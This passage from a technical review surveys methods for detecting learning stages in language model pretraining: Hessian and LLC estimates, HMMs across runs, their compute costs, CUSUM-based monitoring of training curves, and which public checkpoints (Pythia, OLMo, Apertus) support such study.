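Two 32-billion-parameter models, one from OLMo-2 and one from OLMo-3, are among the largest with published results from multiple points in training. *How2Everything* (2026) scored each at eight pretraining checkpoints on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The OLMo-2 model's score rose from 1.8 to 17.7 during pretraining, then doubled to 35.5 after midtraining, a planned change of data and learning rate. Eight checkpoints are too few to determine when any change happened within pretraining.

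Skill-agnostic studies have mostly used smaller models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) tracks curvature through the training of OLMo-2 7B. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures the loss geometry of every attention head and feed-forward block in Pythia-1B. It also cites work that applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

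The table gives a large example for each method, though larger ones may exist.

| Method | Model | Year | Data over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken power law fitted to the total loss (Mircea and colleagues) | OLMo-7B | 2025 | Published loss curve |
| Loss on single tokens (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5 billion parameters | 2026 | Checkpoints from one run |
| Hidden Markov model (van der Wal and colleagues) | Pythia-410M | 2025 | 154 checkpoints from each of ten runs |
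| Curvature along the update (Kalra and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B | 2026 | Pretraining and midtraining checkpoints |
| Fisher information of each component (Ji and colleagues) | Pythia-1B | 2026 | 154 checkpoints |
| Effective rank (Li and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | 2025 | Checkpoints from one run |
| Regression on word statistics (Michaelov and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | 2025 | 20 checkpoints |
| Test of one skill (*How2Everything*) | OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 32B | 2026 | Eight pretraining checkpoints each |

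Some measurements exist for larger models, but only after training. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of gpt-oss-120b, the same finished model for which Prakash and Martin estimated α. This shows that the Hessian spectrum can be estimated at that size.

### What would the measurements cost?

At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model takes 200 GB, so 1,000 checkpoints take 200 TB. Saving AdamW's two running averages for each weight, at four bytes each, adds 800 GB per checkpoint and brings the total to a petabyte. Most detectors need only the weights, but preconditioned sharpness also needs the running average of squared gradients.

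Computation is easiest to count in forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so computing a gradient costs about three forward passes in all. The main measurements then compare as follows:

- A weight norm needs no passes. It reads each weight once, which takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on a single token.
- CKA needs one forward pass on the test inputs at each checkpoint. The analyst can save the activations and reuse them in every comparison.
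- A Hessian eigenvalue needs one Hessian-vector product per round. Granziol and Juarev compute each product from two gradients, which costs six forward passes. Differentiating the gradient directly costs about nine, according to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026).
- An LLC estimate needs one gradient per sampling step. Billa used 500 steps in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, which comes to 1,500 forward passes.

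Suppose an analyst measures $K$ checkpoints, using $p$ forward passes over $n$ tokens for each, and the run trains on $T$ tokens. The measurements then take this share of the training computation:

$$\frac{p\,n\,K}{3T}$$

The ratio of measurement compute to training compute doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a larger model increases both by the same factor. The table uses 1,000 checkpoints, a million tokens per pass and a training run of 10 trillion tokens.

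| Measurement | Forward passes per checkpoint | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0 | Close to zero |
| CKA | 1 | 0.003% |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue, 100 rounds | 600 | 2% |
| LLC, 500 sampling steps | 1,500 | 5% |

A developer would have enough computing power for any of these, but most outside researchers wouldn't, since 5% of this run takes about as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens.

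The number of rounds needed for the Hessian is uncertain. Granziol and Juarev used ten for gpt-oss-120b, on sequences of 64 tokens, while Kalra and colleagues warn that the usual methods can take hundreds and may still fail to converge. *Taming Curvature* (2026) notes that a random starting vector is less aligned with the top eigenvector in a larger model. The effect is small, though. Going from 100 million to 100 billion weights makes the initial alignment about 32 times weaker, which five more rounds make up for if the top eigenvalue is at least twice as large as any other. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) says the true Hessian spectrum is infeasible to compute for billion-parameter models, which now looks too pessimistic.

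Kalra and colleagues measure curvature without computing the Hessian. They define critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss. To find $\eta_c$, they double or halve a trial learning rate until they have a range that contains it, then narrow the range by binary search. The whole procedure usually takes five or six forward passes. By this measure, curvature continued to rise during the training of OLMo-2 7B. But in smaller models critical sharpness followed the learning-rate schedule, much as ordinary sharpness does, so bends in its curve are weak evidence of a new stage in learning.

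The sampler is a bigger problem for estimating the LLC than the amount of compute needed. Ji and colleagues report that, with standard settings, the samples move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. If the samples are pulled close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects the pull rather than the loss.

Ji and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Fisher information, which they computed for all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. They compared changes in it with changes in how much each component mattered for matching brackets. The median correlation was 0.51, but most of that correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it would be hard to identify which component had changed with a detector based on this measure.

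### What can one run show?

An HMM needs many runs to learn which sequence of states is normal. Van der Wal and colleagues trained no models larger than 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention that Madaan and co-workers trained ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but the intermediate checkpoints aren't public.

An analyst can still search a single run for changepoints, but its checkpoints aren't independent experiments. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, across 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 run. The heads appeared abruptly, and as their number rose, the average norm of the model's query projections fell (correlation −0.75). Both series are short and strongly autocorrelated, so the paper draws no conclusion about which change came first.

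The same problem affects the correlation. If 90% of each series' deviation carried over from one checkpoint to the next, the 45 pairs of readings would contain about as much information as five independent pairs. With five pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in seven.

Branching requires less computation than a second full run. A developer could return to a checkpoint shortly before a candidate boundary and continue training with the data in a different order. Five branches, each covering 2% of the run, would use 10% of the original computation. They would show whether the boundary depended on the exact order of the data, but not whether it depended on the initial weights.

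### Do stages carry over from small models?

The most obvious way around the single-run problem is to learn the stages from many small runs and then look for them in the large one. This has worked over a limited range. HMMs fitted to Pythia models with 31 to 160 million parameters could distinguish the bad 410-million-parameter runs from the others. Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked three measures of how the models represent linguistic information, and the curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. That is encouraging for broad trends, but two curves that rise and level off can correlate strongly even if they bend thousands of steps apart.

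Billa argues that a small model can provide a "geometric roadmap" for a large run. The evidence includes a correlation above 0.92 between RankMe in Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B at 71 of 72 checkpoints. Each correlation compares how seven sets of test prompts rank by RankMe in the two models at the same step. A high correlation shows that the same sets tend to have high RankMe in both models, but it doesn't show whether a transition happens at the same time in both.

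The timing of transitions often changes with model size. Billa's smallest model learned the hardest level of modular arithmetic at step 16,000, and the 85-million-parameter model learned it at step 6,000. The timing doesn't always change smoothly, so an analyst can't always extrapolate from small models. On a task that asks whether six bits contain an odd or even number of ones, the six models took 900, 900, 3,700, 2,500, 600 and 900 steps, in order of size.

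Some transitions happen only in larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how OLMo-2 models choose a label based on examples in the prompt. Both the 1B and 7B models could copy a repeated label at their first tested checkpoints. Between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model learned not to copy when no label was repeated, while the 7B model mostly did so by 42 billion. By 630 billion tokens, the 7B model could also use an item's class to find the right label, which the 1B model never learned to do. An HMM trained only on 1B runs would have no state for this ability.

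Small models can also have stages that larger ones lack. In PolyPythias, benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, 410 million parameters. An HMM fitted to small models assigns every checkpoint of a large run to one of the states it learned, even if none fits. An analyst should therefore check how probable the large run's measurements are under the HMM. Very low probabilities would suggest that the run had entered a state the small models never reached.

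It is also unclear whether to match runs by steps or by tokens. Pythia reaches 2.1 billion tokens at step 1,000, but a run with batches four times as large would reach that total at step 250. Mircea and colleagues found that the slowdown in the loss depended more on steps than on tokens, but this may not be true of other transitions.

Overlapping skills would make stages harder to see even if the timing carried over perfectly. Suppose a model learns 100 skills at random times, and each takes 5% of the run to learn. On average, the model is learning five skills at any moment, and that number typically varies by about 45%. With 10,000 skills, the average is 500 and the variation is only about 4.5%. Any measure that adds the skills together therefore gets smoother as the number of independently learned skills grows.

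Early checkpoints from the large run may be a better guide than finished small models. Biderman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which partly trained versions of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which training texts the final model memorised.

### What would detection during training require?

All the analysis described so far can be done after the run ends. A monitor that works during training needs a causal filter, which uses only past readings. Such filters react late. For example, an average over the last 100 readings lags behind a steady trend by about 50 readings. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but adds to the delay.

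A running version of CUSUM shows the size of this trade-off. Let $z$ be the difference between a reading and its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. After each reading, the monitor updates a score $S$:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S + z - 0.5)$$

It raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold. With noise alone, $S$ tends to fall back to zero, while a lasting rise of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to $S$ per reading on average.

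With a threshold of 5, the monitor detects such a rise after about 10 readings but gives a false alarm about every 940 readings. A million-step run with a reading every 100 steps has 10,000 readings and therefore about 11 false alarms. Monitoring 100 statistics would produce over 1,000. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce this to about one false alarm across all 100 statistics over the whole run, but detection would then take about 24 readings, or 2,400 steps.

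These figures are for independent noise and a known expected value. A loss curve has neither, so a real monitor would need a forecast of the loss and probably a higher threshold.

Frequent measurements must also require little computation. Recording the loss and weight norm adds almost none. Critical sharpness uses the update direction, which the optimiser has already computed, so measuring it on one full batch every 100 steps would add about 2% to the training computation. Estimating the LLC equally often, with 500 full-batch sampling steps each time, would take five times as much computation as the training itself.

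The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm is expensive if it stops a very large run, but not if it only leads the developer to keep extra checkpoints. A developer could save a checkpoint every 100 steps, keep only the latest 30, and preserve all 30 whenever an alarm went off. Thirty checkpoints of the 100-billion-parameter model would take 6 TB. Even if the alarm came 24 readings late, the preserved checkpoints would often reach back to the start of the change, and the developer would not have to store thousands of others.

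Intervening in the run would also require targeted tests. For example, Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could rebalance the data if an undesirable bias began to emerge, but an alarm that doesn't test for specific skills wouldn't identify the bias.

### What is public?

Outside researchers depend on open checkpoints, and the spacing between checkpoints limits which transitions they can date. Pythia has dense early checkpoints, but its models and training runs are small by current standards. The OLMo-2 family goes up to 32 billion parameters. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* counts 267 public checkpoints for one OLMo model. For the 1B model, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a separate early-training release with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also uses two 7-billion-parameter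 models from LLM360, Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of text and code.

According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3-7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus-8B has one about every 210 billion. Apertus is useful for studying a long run because its checkpoints extend to 15 trillion tokens. But if its induction heads form at the usual time, its first trained checkpoint comes about 200 billion tokens too late to capture their formation.

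Public releases can also contain false stage boundaries. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) excluded duplicate uploads from the BLOOM checkpoints. Two identical checkpoints would look like a pause in learning, possibly followed by a jump. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the final OLMo 2 7B and 13B models, like Olmo 3 32B, are merges of several midtraining runs. The last change in their weights therefore comes from merging rather than ordinary training.

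Researchers at large AI companies have published work on training stages, but they used open models. Most of Kalra's co-authors work at Meta, and their study followed OLMo-2. Several of Li's co-authors work at Google, and their study used OLMo-2 and Pythia. It is harder to tell how leading developers monitor their own runs. Biderman and colleagues base their account of laboratories' loss checks on personal communication and know of no clear public description.
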